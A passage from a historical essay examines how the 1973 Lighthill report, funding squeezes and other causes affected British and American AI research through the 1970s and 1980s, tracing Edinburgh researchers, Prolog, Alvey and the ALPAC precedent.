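Michie dates the end of the Freddy robot project to February 1973, two months before the SRC published the report. The private version could still have caused the cancellation. Flowers had received it eleven months earlier, and Michie adds that it circulated informally among government departments and agencies. Freddy, which had a camera and an arm, was also the kind of project Lighthill had criticised most. Of the British decisions, this one looks most like a direct result of his report.

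Work on Freddy II continued until 1976 despite the cancellation. The team may have finished on money it already had, or the SRC may have refused to renew a grant but still paid what it had promised. Michie's article does not give the sum involved. Williams and colleagues note that members of the team later wrote RAPT, a language in which an engineer describes how parts should fit together instead of how the arm should move.

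The request for a DEC-10 has a more encouraging history. By 1977 David Warren and his colleagues had written a compiler that translated Prolog, a programming language based on logic, into instructions for the DECsystem-10, the maker's later name for the same line of computers. They needed one of these machines to test the compiler, so they must have had access to one by then.

The SRC had meanwhile begun supplying shared computing. In July 1976, Alonso reports, it promoted a network linking Edinburgh, Manchester, the Atlas Computer Laboratory and its own Rutherford Laboratory. A year later its committee on interactive computing set up a group to advise on the software that AI researchers needed. The Sussex philosopher Aaron Sloman chaired the group, and Rod Burstall and Alan Bundy of Edinburgh were members. Whoever paid for the DEC-10, by 1977 the SRC was consulting AI researchers about software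 rather than refusing them a machine. The wait still did some harm, since Sutherland had thought much British work far behind the Americans even in 1972.

In 1974, a year after publishing Lighthill's argument that AI was not a distinct subject, the SRC set up a standing Artificial Intelligence Panel. Lighthill had expected automation and brain research to separate, which would have made it natural for the SRC to fund them separately. Sutherland had asked for a single panel, and Michie had argued against one.

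A panel can also restrict funding, however, and Michie thought the separation happened anyway, through what researchers felt able to ask for. He called the result a "shotgun divorce" between the researchers who built useful systems and those who studied the mind. In his account, officials still felt in the 1980s that they could properly support the machine side or the brain side but not the research connecting them. An applicant could present planning and search as operations research, the study of how to run organisations efficiently, and logic programming as ordinary computer science. Machine learning was harder to present as something else, and Michie thought it suffered more. If he was right, a list of the SRC's committees would not show the damage, because researchers had adapted their proposals before any committee saw them.

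### Edinburgh's own review

The University of Edinburgh made the largest organisational change, and it had reasons unrelated to Lighthill. Quarrels among senior staff had continued in the School of Artificial Intelligence, so the University Court, the governing body, appointed a committee under the physicist Norman Feather. The committee consulted people inside and outside the university and reported in 1974.

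Howe writes that the Feather committee recommended keeping research in AI but proposed large changes in how the university organised it. A single Department of Artificial Intelligence replaced the School's four units. Meltzer headed it until he retired in 1977, and Howe succeeded him. Michie got a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit, and Longuet-Higgins chose to leave for Sussex. Michie's unit was small, but the University of Edinburgh's *Images relating to the History of Artificial Intelligence* lists him as its director until 1984.

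The quarrels explain why the university wanted new arrangements and housed Michie apart from the others, but not why anyone had to recommend that AI research continue at all. The university could presumably have closed it in 1973, and the Lighthill report, published by the university's main sponsor in the subject, made the case for doing so. Lighthill later claimed credit for creating the atmosphere in which Edinburgh could reorganise. He may have been right, but that does not mean he caused the reorganisation, which the university had been attempting in one form or another since 1970.

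The new department also began teaching undergraduates, which the School had not done. It launched a course on computational modelling in 1974/75, an introductory course in 1978/79 and a joint degree with linguistics in 1982. Teaching gave the university a reason to keep the department that did not depend on the SRC's judgement, but the staff had to write the courses from scratch and had less time for research.

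### How severe the cut was

Howe gives the bleakest judgement of any insider. He writes that the report provoked "a massive loss of confidence in AI by the academic establishment" in Britain, and to a lesser extent in the United States, and that this loss lasted a decade. He ran the department for most of that time, so he had firsthand experience of seeking funding. But he was describing opinion, which can fall much further than grants do.

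The firmest figure comes from Williams and colleagues, who call the years after the report a lean time and record that the department had only four academic staff by 1979. That is low for what had been one of the world's main centres of AI, and it needs some explanation.

Burstall and Gordon Plotkin left the department that same year but stayed at Edinburgh, joining the Theory Group in computer science. If the count of four was made after their move, including them gives six. The four may also exclude Michie, whose unit was separate. The move was a loss to British AI only if Burstall and Plotkin's work on the theory of computation no longer counted as AI.

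The count of four permanent academic posts also does not measure how much the SRC was paying. Universities paid their permanent academic staff, while research grants paid for assistants and fellows on short contracts. The count therefore shows only that the university did not expand the department. In 1979 Bundy and four co-authors published a paper on MECHO, a program that solved school mechanics problems. The paper had more authors than the department had academic staff, so other people were clearly working there, either on grants or as students.

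Howe reports that the department's staff grew from 4 to 15 after the government launched the Alvey programme, its national research effort in information technology, in 1983. Since the department grew this much when money arrived, it had probably been short of money before.

Alonso, a computer scientist and former vice-chair of the AISB, thinks the winter was "rather mild". Besides the SRC's panel, network and advisory group, he points to the AI courses that began at Edinburgh and Sussex in 1974–75, along with a cognitive studies programme at Sussex, and to the grants the SRC kept awarding to Edinburgh staff, including Michie. In January 1973 Clowes had described the AISB as "hanging by a thread", but it held its first conference at Brighton in 1974, adopted a constitution as an independent learned society that October and steadily gained members.

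This is good evidence that British AI survived, and Michie's grants in particular show that the SRC had not blacklisted its most prominent critic. It is weaker evidence about money, partly because universities launched the courses. The AISB drew members from the rest of Europe as well as Britain, and held its 1978 and 1980 conferences in Hamburg and Amsterdam, so its growth partly reflects the spread of AI on the Continent. Alonso names grants without giving their size, so a researcher who had gone from running a robot laboratory to holding a modest grant for one assistant would appear on his list as a success.

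Alonso also cites, as a sign of goodwill, a 1972 recommendation by the SRC's panel on long-range computing that the Council create at least one more major centre of machine intelligence. But the recommendation came before the report had taken effect, and Michie's account of what followed suggests the opposite. He thought the plan was close to being carried out, and that officials "shunted" it out of the way when Lighthill's report arrived.

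So people could be describing two different losses. The decline may have been moderate compared with what British AI had in 1972, with one big project ended and many smaller grants continuing. It was much worse compared with what the SRC's own advisers had just recommended, because a planned expansion turned into several years of getting by. Researchers who had expected the expansion would naturally remember a disaster, while Alonso, working from committee minutes and newsletters half a century later, would find that much of the work had continued.

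The report kept its authority, and nine years later people who wanted to fund AI still thought they had to respond to Lighthill first. In a pamphlet of October 1982, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer supported new public funding for AI. They argued, as Alonso summarises it, that Lighthill had been right in 1973 but would have been wrong in 1982.

### Other causes in Britain

Some of the SRC's doubts were older than the report. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the Council was already worried by the early 1970s that British AI was not delivering the results its researchers had promised. Flowers, the SRC's chairman, was harsher in a 1971 letter to Lighthill, calling the subject "very much the preserve of experts and perhaps sometimes plausible charlatans". Agar read out part of the letter at a panel discussion published by the Archives of IT. Since Flowers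 was suspicious before the review, some of what looks like Lighthill's influence on the SRC may be Flowers's own opinion, which Lighthill's name made easier to act on.

Flowers chaired the SRC, but its specialists were recommending more money. If his doubts had been enough to overrule them, he probably would not have needed an outside report, especially one by a mathematician as eminent as Lighthill. The report mattered most because it gave him something to set against his own committee's advice.

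Lam, who had compared such committees to juries, thought that without the report the scientific establishment would have kept "hunting" between favourable and unfavourable views of AI, making somewhat random decisions. With the report, committees would tend to reject doubtful applications. This would reduce AI funding without any committee member deciding to cut it, and would leave very little trace in the minutes. It also fits the mixed record that Alonso found, since strong applications would still succeed.

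Public money was also getting scarce. Oil prices rose steeply from October 1973, the government announced deep cuts in planned spending that December, and Britain had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund in 1976. The crisis also affected the AISB's meeting of 5 January 1974, when about 30 people sat in a cold lecture theatre during power shortages and a railway dispute. Retail prices rose by about 24 per cent in 1975, so a grant fixed in pounds lost roughly a fifth of its value that year unless the SRC topped it up.

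The funding squeeze cannot explain the end of the Freddy project, which came eight months before the oil shock. It is a much more likely reason that the Edinburgh department stayed small from 1974 to 1979. British universities were short of money for new posts, and a young department with few undergraduates would have struggled to get them even if Lighthill had praised it. The squeeze would probably also have affected the expansion that the computing panel wanted. If the SRC had approved a new centre in late 1972, the centre would have had about a year to hire people before the cuts began.

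Separating the report's effect from that of the funding squeeze would require comparing AI with a neighbouring field that had the same funder but no similar report, such as general computing research. If SRC grants for AI fell much further than grants for programming languages or computer design between 1972 and 1979, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the combined effect of the report and AI's own failures. Howe, Michie and Alonso do not make that comparison. Burstall and Plotkin's move is weak evidence that computer science at Edinburgh had room for researchers in 1979, but theorists also have good intellectual reasons to join a theory group.

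### The American cutbacks

American researchers also remember the 1970s as a bad time, but in the United States the pressure began before Lighthill wrote his report. Most of the public money came from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which asked for little in return during its first decade of supporting AI. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives the example of Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, which spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives.

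In 1969, amid public anger over the Vietnam War and the military's role in universities, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research with a "direct and apparent" military use. The same year, Lawrence Roberts took over DARPA's computing office and set up a formal AI programme with its own budget line. This made AI spending easier to inspect, and Roberts had to defend it to the department and to Congress. Researchers began writing interim reports and promising tangible results.

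Researchers felt constrained, and the National Research Council agrees that to some extent they were. But it finds that DARPA's money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much". The laboratories' main loss was the freedom to choose their own problems.

DARPA's speech programme ended for reasons specific to the programme. Roberts started it in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, committing $3 million a year for five years and planning to continue for another five. He wanted a system that would understand 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers, including Allen Newell, persuaded him to aim lower, proposing 1,000 words, a quiet room, a limited number of speakers and a restricted subject.

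Five years later, Carnegie Mellon's program HARPY came closest to that target and may have beaten it. Researchers and DARPA managers had not settled at the outset exactly how to test the systems, so they could not agree on whether the programme had succeeded. Some of the managers thought it had failed, and DARPA dropped the second five years. Lighthill had been scathing about such spending, but the National Research Council's account of the decision does not mention him. DARPA learned from the dispute over testing, and when it returned to large-scale speech research in 1984, its managers and researchers agreed on evaluation methods in advance.

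Lighthill's report probably did affect American funding for robotics. The National Research Council writes that it led the Defense Department to set up a panel, the American Study Group, to assess DARPA's AI work. The panel included leading AI researchers, yet it raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. Its findings informed George Heilmeier, who later became DARPA's director, and the agency moved funds from robotics to research with a defined military mission. The Stanford Research Institute, which had built the mobile robot Shakey, was among the institutions hurt by the change. Nilsson and Rosen, who had both written to Flowers, worked there, so in hindsight their institute's funding was at stake as well as their field's reputation.

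Even here, the report reinforced a shift that had already begun. The Mansfield Amendment had required defense-funded research to have military relevance for four years, and a robot that pushed boxes around a room was hard to defend on those terms. Someone in Washington would probably have questioned it eventually. The Lighthill report prompted the questions when they came, and perhaps made the shift faster and harsher for robotics than for other topics.

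An American agency lost patience with open-ended AI research for domestic reasons, so something similar might well have happened in Britain without Lighthill's report. But if the report could help to redirect money at that agency, which had never asked for it, it would be strange for it to have had no effect on the council that published it.

### How the 1970s became a winter

The term "AI winter" came later, in 1984, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a public debate on the subject at its annual meeting. Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, who had both worked in AI during the 1970s, warned that business had become far too excited about AI. They described a chain reaction, like the one in a nuclear winter, in which pessimism would spread from researchers to the press and then to funders, and serious research would stop.

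Those who warned of an "AI winter" around 1984 were predicting the end of a boom that was still under way. Companies were investing heavily in expert systems, programs that apply an expert's rules to a narrow subject, and in special computers to run them. That market began to collapse about three years later. The slump helped the phrase catch on, and writers applied it to the 1970s as well. By 1990 Michie was using it, in quotation marks, for Britain after Lighthill. Histories now commonly list a first winter from about 1974 to 1980 and a second from 1987.

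The historian Thomas Haigh disputes that there was an AI winter in the 1970s in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He accepts that AI had prominent critics from the late 1960s on, but finds that its research community grew steadily through the 1970s. According to his lecture slides, membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, or about 23 per cent a year. AI also gained new textbooks and a regular place in computer science degrees during those years.

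Joining an interest group takes little effort, so the membership figures are better evidence of how many people were interested in AI than of how many had grants. They also cover a mainly American society. A field can grow worldwide while one country's share of it shrinks, which is what Michie believed had happened. In an interview with the podcast network TWiT, Haigh himself allowed that MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had felt a funding "frost". He suggested that the story of a general freeze came mostly from insiders at such laboratories, who were losing easy government money. This matches the National Research Council's finding fairly well, provided that the laboratories were losing easy money rather than government funding in general.

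Those insiders were also the people best placed to write the history. Minsky had lived through the change at MIT and helped to popularise the metaphor, and Howe and Michie wrote the recollections on which accounts of Edinburgh still rely. The resulting picture could be lopsided even if none of them exaggerated, because people such as the students who took the new courses in 1975 had no lost grants to remember.

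Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist who has studied the history of AI at Edinburgh, objects to the metaphor of AI summers and winters. Speaking on the same Archives of IT panel as Agar, Galanos argued that it draws attention away from small innovations, which continue through both. Prolog is an example from the supposed British winter. Time-sharing and computer networks, which developed partly to serve AI researchers, also do not fit neatly into a story of boom and bust. Agar said that the crash of the early 1970s had many causes, although he also credited Lighthill's comments with setting off a wave of cuts around the world.

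The winter metaphor causes a further problem when people use it to measure funding. Howe's winter lasts ten years and ends with Alvey in 1983. Michie's was still going on in 1990, when he thought it "may now in political and financial terms be nearing an end", because he counted Alvey's avoidance of the words "artificial intelligence" as part of it. Howe was describing confidence and Michie a barrier between two kinds of research, so neither set of dates shows what happened to grants. Haigh, in a later column for Communications of the ACM, dates the only real AI winter to the two decades after the collapse of expert systems, which means it was just starting when Michie thought the British one might be over.

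## Where people and research topics went, 1973 to 1990

The grant records for these years are patchy, but the people working on AI at Edinburgh when Lighthill's report came out are fairly easy to trace. Some left the university, some left the subject, and others carried on with much the same research under a different name. Public funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, but by then several of the people it might have supported had settled elsewhere.

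### The Edinburgh researchers

Alan Bundy, who joined Meltzer's theorem-proving group in 1971, recalls in the Archives of IT's *Alan Bundy Full Interview Transcript* (2020) that the university nearly broke up the School. According to rumour, the review committee planned to divide the School's groups among departments such as psychology, computer science and engineering. This plan closely resembled the split that Lighthill had forecast for AI everywhere. The research fellows and PhD students wanted to stay together because they collaborated well, even though the professors did not, and because they thought AI was a subject of its own. They sent the committee two petitions, which Bundy helped to organise. He believes the petitions changed the committee's mind, though he may overrate their effect.

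Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex in 1974. A shortage of money can hardly have forced him out, since the Royal Society had made him a research professor in 1968 and he kept that post until he retired in 1988. Bushell, the Royal Society archivist, thinks that Longuet-Higgins's decision not to defend the department against Lighthill damaged his relations with Michie and probably hastened the move. Several younger researchers went with him, including Mark Steedman, Stephen Isard and Geoffrey Hinton, so the research group that Edinburgh lost stayed in Britain.

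Michie stayed at Edinburgh, directing his small separate unit, and turned from robots to machine learning. Companies were becoming interested in expert systems, but extracting an expert's rules by interview was slow because experts often cannot explain how they reach a decision. Michie wanted the computer to work out the rules from examples.

Ross Quinlan developed ID3, a program that derives rules from examples, after Michie encouraged him at Stanford. Given a factory's records of good and bad batches of a chemical, with the temperature, pressure and supplier for each, ID3 finds the question that best separates good batches from bad, such as whether the temperature was high. It repeats this within each group until every group is all good or all bad. The resulting chains of questions are the rules. They could be too long for anyone to follow, so Michie and his student Alen Shapiro had people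 divide the problem into smaller ones first. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Curriculum Vitae* for Michie, a rule-based program of 1984 raised the yield of a Westinghouse uranium plant from under 85 to about 95 per cent and saved more than $10 million a year. A CV is likely to include its subject's best results, but this was a practical success of the kind Lighthill had asked for.

Michie later complained that machine learning was hard to present to funders under another name, but he had managed it himself with expert systems, which were much easier to sell to industry than a theory of intelligence. In 1980 he founded a British Computer Society group on expert systems. In 1983 he helped to found the Turing Institute in Glasgow, a laboratory that did AI research and worked directly for companies until it closed in 1994.

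Austin Tate left AI for a time. He had come to Edinburgh in 1972 to do a PhD with Michie on planning, which means getting a computer to work out a sequence of actions. He worked briefly on assembly plans for Freddy and then joined a project that combined AI with operations research and took its problems from the Central Electricity Generating Board. The project probably led to his best-known contribution, a method that uses knowledge of the subject to break a broad task into smaller ones.

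In an interview for the University of Edinburgh's AI history project, Tate says that there was then little investment in AI for five or six years, and that Lighthill deserves much of the blame. But he also says that the planning project won a follow-on grant, which he did not take up. He went to the university's regional computing centre instead and led a project that connected Fortran programs to a database. Good planning research could still get funding, but a grant lasted only a few years, and a researcher who saw no permanent posts ahead might sensibly prefer a computing centre.

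Others would probably have left anyway. Most of Meltzer's group were in their twenties and on short contracts, and Bundy had expected to move on himself until he got a lectureship. Robert Kowalski went to Imperial College London, and Robert Boyer and J Moore, both from Texas, returned to the United States. Bundy also blames Lighthill for the fall in the department's permanent staff from six to four. But Meltzer retired and Burstall and Plotkin moved, which accounts for three of the six, so the department shrank because the university did not replace them all.

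### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton is the most famous of the researchers who left. He came to Edinburgh as a student in 1972 to work on neural networks with Longuet-Higgins, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his research on them.

Longuet-Higgins, Hinton's supervisor, had just given up neural networks. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh's history project in 2024 that Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU had helped convince Longuet-Higgins that programs should manipulate symbols instead. Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert had proved in 1969 that a network with only one layer of adjustable weights cannot do certain simple tasks, such as telling whether two inputs are the same. The other students overstated this result, telling Hinton that the two had proved neural networks useless. Hinton kept promising to switch to symbols if he had no success within six months, then asking for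 another six. All of this would have happened without Lighthill, who was rather sympathetic to research on the brain.

Hinton completed his thesis in 1977. He was a research fellow at Sussex from 1976 to 1978, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Geoffrey Hinton*. He worked there for Aaron Sloman, one of the few people who took his ideas seriously. Then, as he told the computer scientist Andrew Ng in *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, he "couldn't get a job in Britain". He saw an advertisement for fellowships in California and won one.

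Hinton therefore left because of the job market, which he blames on the Lighthill report. He remembers only one lectureship in AI. Isard applied for it, but it went to Harry Barrow, one of Freddy's builders. Bundy and Plotkin also got lectureships when Edinburgh set up its new department in 1974, but those posts were filled by the time Hinton needed one.

Neural networks were so unpopular that Hinton might not have got an AI post even in a good year. He told Ng that people in Britain regarded them as "kind of silly". Steedman analysed music with symbolic methods, which his colleagues respected, but he could not get an AI job either and took one in psychology. His experience is therefore better evidence of a general shortage of posts. It is less certain that the report caused the shortage. Hinton could see that there were no posts, but he was not in a position to know why, and universities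 in those years were short of money for new posts in any subject.

Hinton says that he "basically" agrees with the report, and that Lighthill was decades ahead of his time in seeing that symbolic AI was the wrong approach. This makes him a more credible witness to the harm than Michie or Howe, who had their own research to defend.

After two years in San Diego, Hinton returned to Britain for two years at the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge, according to the Honda Foundation's *Curriculum Vitae of Dr. Geoffrey E. Hinton*. Hinton calls the unit the kind of place one had to go to do AI. A British funder therefore supported him between 1980 and 1982, but in a psychology laboratory, where Lighthill thought models of the mind belonged. Hinton had also worked with psychologists and linguists in San Diego. According to UC San Diego's *Nobel Prize Winner Godfather of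 AI Geoffrey Hinton*, that group went on to found the world's first department of cognitive science.

In 1982 Hinton left Britain again, for Carnegie Mellon. Allen Newell, a leader of symbolic AI there, thought neural networks were nonsense but wasn't certain, and he believed a big AI department should have one person working on them. A department as small as Edinburgh's has to cover its teaching and main lines of research, so it can hardly justify hiring someone whom nearly everyone thinks is wrong. The years of scarce funding probably hurt Hinton's chances in Britain more by keeping departments small than by turning people against his ideas.

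### Topics that shrank and topics that grew

Robotics shrank the most. Howe lists the main subjects of the new department's first decade as automated reasoning, cognitive modelling, children's learning and, until 1979, the theory of computation. The list omits robotics, for which the School had been famous.

Lack of money is the best explanation. Freddy had needed a team of at least nine people and special equipment, and its grant had ended. Industry was still interested in the robot. Tate recalls that the General Post Office had given Popplestone a contract to study how it might move and stack parcels. In 1978 Popplestone and two colleagues published RAPT, their language for describing assemblies, and designing a language cost far less than running a robot. When funding returned in the 1980s, the department took up automated assembly again and added unmanned vehicles.

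Research on neural networks, by contrast, declined for intellectual reasons. David Willshaw, who had built the associative memory with Longuet-Higgins, turned to studying how connections form between a frog's eye and its brain. His colleagues lost interest in artificial networks even though Lighthill had approved of models of the brain.

Automated reasoning did well, partly because it was cheap. It required a computer and a few clever people, whom Meltzer had already recruited. Bundy says in his Archives of IT interview that Meltzer chose good people and let them set their own direction. Around 1973, Boyer and Moore began a program that proved theorems by mathematical induction. For example, to prove that reversing a list twice gives back the original list, it is enough to show that this is true of an empty list, and that if it is true of a list, it is still true after adding an item. Together,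 these steps cover lists of every length, which testing could not do. Researchers still use a descendant of the program, called ACL2.

The programming language Prolog also came out of this research. In 1971 Kowalski and Donald Kuehner described an efficient way to search for proofs, and Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille worked with Kowalski on the idea that such a search could run a program.

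In Prolog, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by trying to prove something from them. Suppose the facts are that Ann is a parent of David, Ann is a parent of Bob, and Bob is a parent of Carol, and the rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If a user asks for Carol's grandparent, the program looks for someone who is a parent of one of Carol's parents. It tries Ann and David first, finds no fact that makes David a parent of Carol, then goes back and tries Ann and Bob. Bob is a parent of Carol, so it answers "Ann". The programmer does not have to write instructions for the search.

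The idea behind Prolog was elegant, but the language ran too slowly to attract many users until David Warren and his colleagues at Edinburgh wrote a compiler for the DECsystem-10. Williams and colleagues say that this robust version opened the way to widespread use of Prolog. The compiler needed the American computer that Edinburgh had pressed the SRC to buy, so the availability of that machine explains Prolog's growth better than any change in funding policy does.

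Bundy's first funded project was MECHO, the program for school mechanics problems. It translated the English into logical formulae, extracted equations from them and solved the equations. To avoid trying every legal step of algebra, its solver used knowledge about the solving process itself, an approach Bundy called meta-level inference. To solve 3x + 2x = 10, for example, a solver can follow a general policy of first reducing the number of times x appears and then undoing whatever surrounds the one that is left. The policy works for many equations and rules out most of the useless steps. Because this knowledge concerns how to search and not any one subject, MECHO is a good example of the general research whose value Lighthill had doubted.

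Bundy found that the wording of textbook problems gave away which model to use. A ship, for example, might be treated as a moving point in one problem and a floating vessel in another. He wanted to know how a program could choose a model without such hints. Then, on a compulsory training course for new lecturers, he met a forestry lecturer who built mathematical models of ecosystems. They won a grant for ECO, a program that helped ecologists without much mathematics build such models, and worked on it for about six years. Bundy changed topic because of intellectual interest and a lucky meeting.

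The growth of research on children's learning is harder to reconcile with Lighthill's influence, because he had thought the 1970s too early for programs that taught in ordinary English. But his objection hardly applied to the work of Howe's laboratory, which mainly used LOGO, a programming language developed at MIT. In LOGO the child instructs the computer, which does not have to understand English or the pupil. The child types commands to move forward or turn, and a small motorised cart called a turtle moves across the floor and draws its path. Repeating "forward 50, right 90" four times draws a square. If the angle is wrong, the child can see that the shape does not close and correct the program.

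Howe and his colleagues studied how LOGO affected children's mathematics, and two researchers studied how controlling a turtle helped an autistic child to communicate. Howe led the department for most of the period, which must have helped this research. The arrival of cheap microcomputers turned the research into a product, the Edinburgh Turtle, which a small firm began making under licence in 1981. British schools bought more than 1,000.

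Cognitive science also grew. In 1969 Longuet-Higgins had founded the School of Epistemics at Edinburgh, an interdisciplinary group for people interested in the mind. When he left, the philosopher Barry Richards took it over, and the AI department lent it staff and paid for some of its students. It became the Centre for Cognitive Science in 1985 and the base for Edinburgh's later strength in language processing. Lighthill's approval of category C may have made such research easier to fund, but the term "cognitive science" was also spreading abroad. Alonso notes that in 1979 psychologists who felt alienated from the AISB joined the new Cognitive Science Society, which was American.

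### The Fifth Generation, Alvey and a new name

Public money for AI came back partly because of Prolog. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. Its planners based the machines on logic programming, and Howe says Edinburgh Prolog strongly influenced them. Research from Meltzer's group thus helped create the foreign competition that alarmed British industry.

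That year the government set up a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. According to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, the industry had asked for the committee because it was worried about the threat from overseas. The Alvey programme was to cost £350 million over five years, with industry contributing, and to end in June 1988. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, asked why a government that advocated withdrawing from the market would spend so much on one industry. The industry's request is surely part of the answer.

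In 1982, Needham and Swinnerton-Dyer judged that Lighthill's report had been "right for its day". This verdict was tactful, because it let the SRC's successor, the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC), fund AI without admitting that the SRC had made a mistake in 1973.

It was also partly true. Expert systems had begun to do useful work, and Howe thinks their success gradually repaired the damage from the report. But expert systems depend on detailed knowledge of one subject, as did DENDRAL, which Lighthill had praised. Their success supported his view of automation and had little bearing on category B. Prolog is harder to reconcile with the claim that he had been right in his day. Kowalski and Kuehner had published their theorem-proving method in 1971, and Lighthill had counted theorem proving among the disappointments. He could hardly have foreseen a programming language, but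 basic research often has benefits that nobody foresaw.

Lighthill approved of Alvey because it served industry, and it was closer to his idea of good research than Freddy had been. A written answer in Hansard (1988) describes the programme's work as "pre-competitive", meaning that companies and universities shared early research before the companies developed rival products. The Department of Trade and Industry, the Ministry of Defence and SERC funded it jointly. AI, called intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS), was one of four main subjects, alongside software engineering, chip design and the interface between people and machines, so it received only part of the £350 million.

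Alonso suggests, with some irony, that AI had only needed a new brand, but the new name also put knowledge first, and Lighthill had argued that successful programs depended on knowledge. The old subjects were able to return under this name. As the Edinburgh department grew from 4 academic staff to 15, it expanded in robotics, mathematical reasoning and language processing as well as in knowledge-based systems. The programme even funded a five-year project at Edinburgh to recognise continuous speech, although Lighthill had thought such spending a waste.

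### What the gap cost

Restarting took time. The government announced its decision in April 1983. A year later, a fifth of the way through the programme's planned life, more than 200 applications had arrived, but the first major contract was only a week or so old (Hansard, 1984).

Trained people were a tighter limit than money. Edinburgh began a master's degree in knowledge-based systems in 1983, which grew to 40 or 50 graduates a year. A student who finished it in 1984 and then spent three years on a PhD would have been ready in 1987, with one year of the programme left. The department was also too small to answer the many requests for help it received from companies. Howe's solution was a separate non-profit body, the Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute, which opened in July 1983. Sutherland had warned of roughly this shortage in 1972.

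The gap would have done much more harm if all the work had stopped. Warren's compiler and Bundy's reasoning programs gave the department a base for expansion. The commercial work that universities were taking on in the early 1980s paid for a fellowship that brought Tate back to AI, and he became the institute's director in 1985. He had learned software engineering and project management during his years at the computing centre, and these skills were useful because the institute had to fund itself. It broke even from the start and came to employ about twenty technical staff.

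Research that a few people could do on an ordinary computer survived the funding cuts much better than research that needed a team and special equipment. Edinburgh, for example, kept Prolog going but lost its lead in robotics. Ideas that most of the field thought wrong also did badly, because there were too few posts to risk on them.

Alvey did not bring British AI lasting stability either. In October 1985, according to Hansard (1985), a minister told the Commons that the government had not yet decided what support would follow the programme. An industry committee proposed an ambitious successor the next year, but the government settled for a smaller national programme and relied more on European schemes. The official evaluation, Guy's *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991), came out three years after the programme was due to end, long after ministers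 had made that choice. Bundy remembers a second, milder downturn after Alvey, caused by AI again not meeting expectations.

In *Look Back in Alvey*, Brian Oakley, who directed the programme from 1983 to 1987, wrote that it had brought companies and universities closer together, introduced new techniques into industry and created a pool of highly skilled people, but had not yet led to many commercially successful products. He put much of the blame on high interest rates, which had discouraged companies from investing. A director is likely to look for causes outside his own programme, but his main point, that funding research does not ensure that anyone will turn it into products, is reasonable.

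In 1983, British AI most lacked skilled people. Money could repair this part of the loss fairly quickly, but bringing back people who had built careers abroad was harder. Hinton spent most of the Alvey years at Carnegie Mellon and moved to Toronto in 1987.

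## What studies of research funding cuts have measured

British AI faced a hostile report, a squeeze on public money and disappointing results within about three years, so its history cannot show how much damage each did. Economists have since studied funding cuts whose effects are easier to separate from other causes. The closest precedent for Lighthill's report is the 1966 American report on machine translation. Its effects are as hard to isolate as those in the British case, but it shows that what happens to a field can differ greatly from what its reviewers recommended.

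### Machine translation after 1966

By 1964 the US Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about a decade. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce. According to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), a history of the committee's report, two members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

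In *Language and Machines* (1966), the ALPAC committee held that an agency could justify research either as challenging science relevant to its work or as a likely way to cut costs soon. It judged machine translation by the second test, because the agencies had paid for it mainly to cut costs. People who read unedited machine translations of physics texts took 21 per cent longer than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Machine translation corrected by hand cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for human translators on contract. Translators were not scarce, since about 500 were looking for work through the US Employment Service. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation.

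The ALPAC report recommended that the agencies support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science rather than stop all the research. It also called for competent people to judge proposals on scientific worth, and for practical help for human translators, such as better glossaries. Pierce later suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, spread over four or five centres. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's committee on science policy, put this proposal in a covering letter because people feared that officials who read only the report would end support for linguistics too.

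Lighthill's advice was almost the reverse, since ALPAC gave up on the application and tried to protect the general research.

Hutchins writes that the 1966 ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, and that for years an interest in the subject was "almost shameful". But he notes that projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had already closed, and that the Georgetown project, whose system ALPAC criticised, had received no funding since 1963. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975, and the Texas group started again in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. ALPAC's total of $20 million spent on machine translation over ten years included computer equipment, work on other subjects and $59,000 for the committee itself. Hutchins puts the real figure nearer $12 to $13 million.

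He thinks ALPAC was right about the quality of the translations but wrong to consider only the American government's need to read Russian. Research continued in Europe and Japan, where more people needed translation, so it is hard to blame the subject alone for the long gap in American research. But the agencies had already lost patience with some projects, and without the report they might still have let others lapse, but more slowly.

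### Cuts unrelated to a field's prospects

To measure the harm a funding cut does, economists need cases where the field's weakness did not cause the cut. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues looked for such cases in the grant records of 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. They identified 61 narrow federal programmes, each covering a subject such as heart disease, whose funding fell by at least 40 per cent in a year and later recovered. They excluded programmes whose funding had changed by more than 30 per cent in either of the two preceding years.

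The researchers then compared about 1,300 people who had drawn most of their money from these programmes with about 16,700 whose programmes had no such cut. Suppose two laboratories in the same biology department each publish ten papers a year. One loses its programme and drops to seven papers, while the other drops to nine because the whole department is having a bad year. The comparison attributes two of the three lost papers to the cut. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*, and it works only if the two laboratories' output would have changed by the same amount without the cut.

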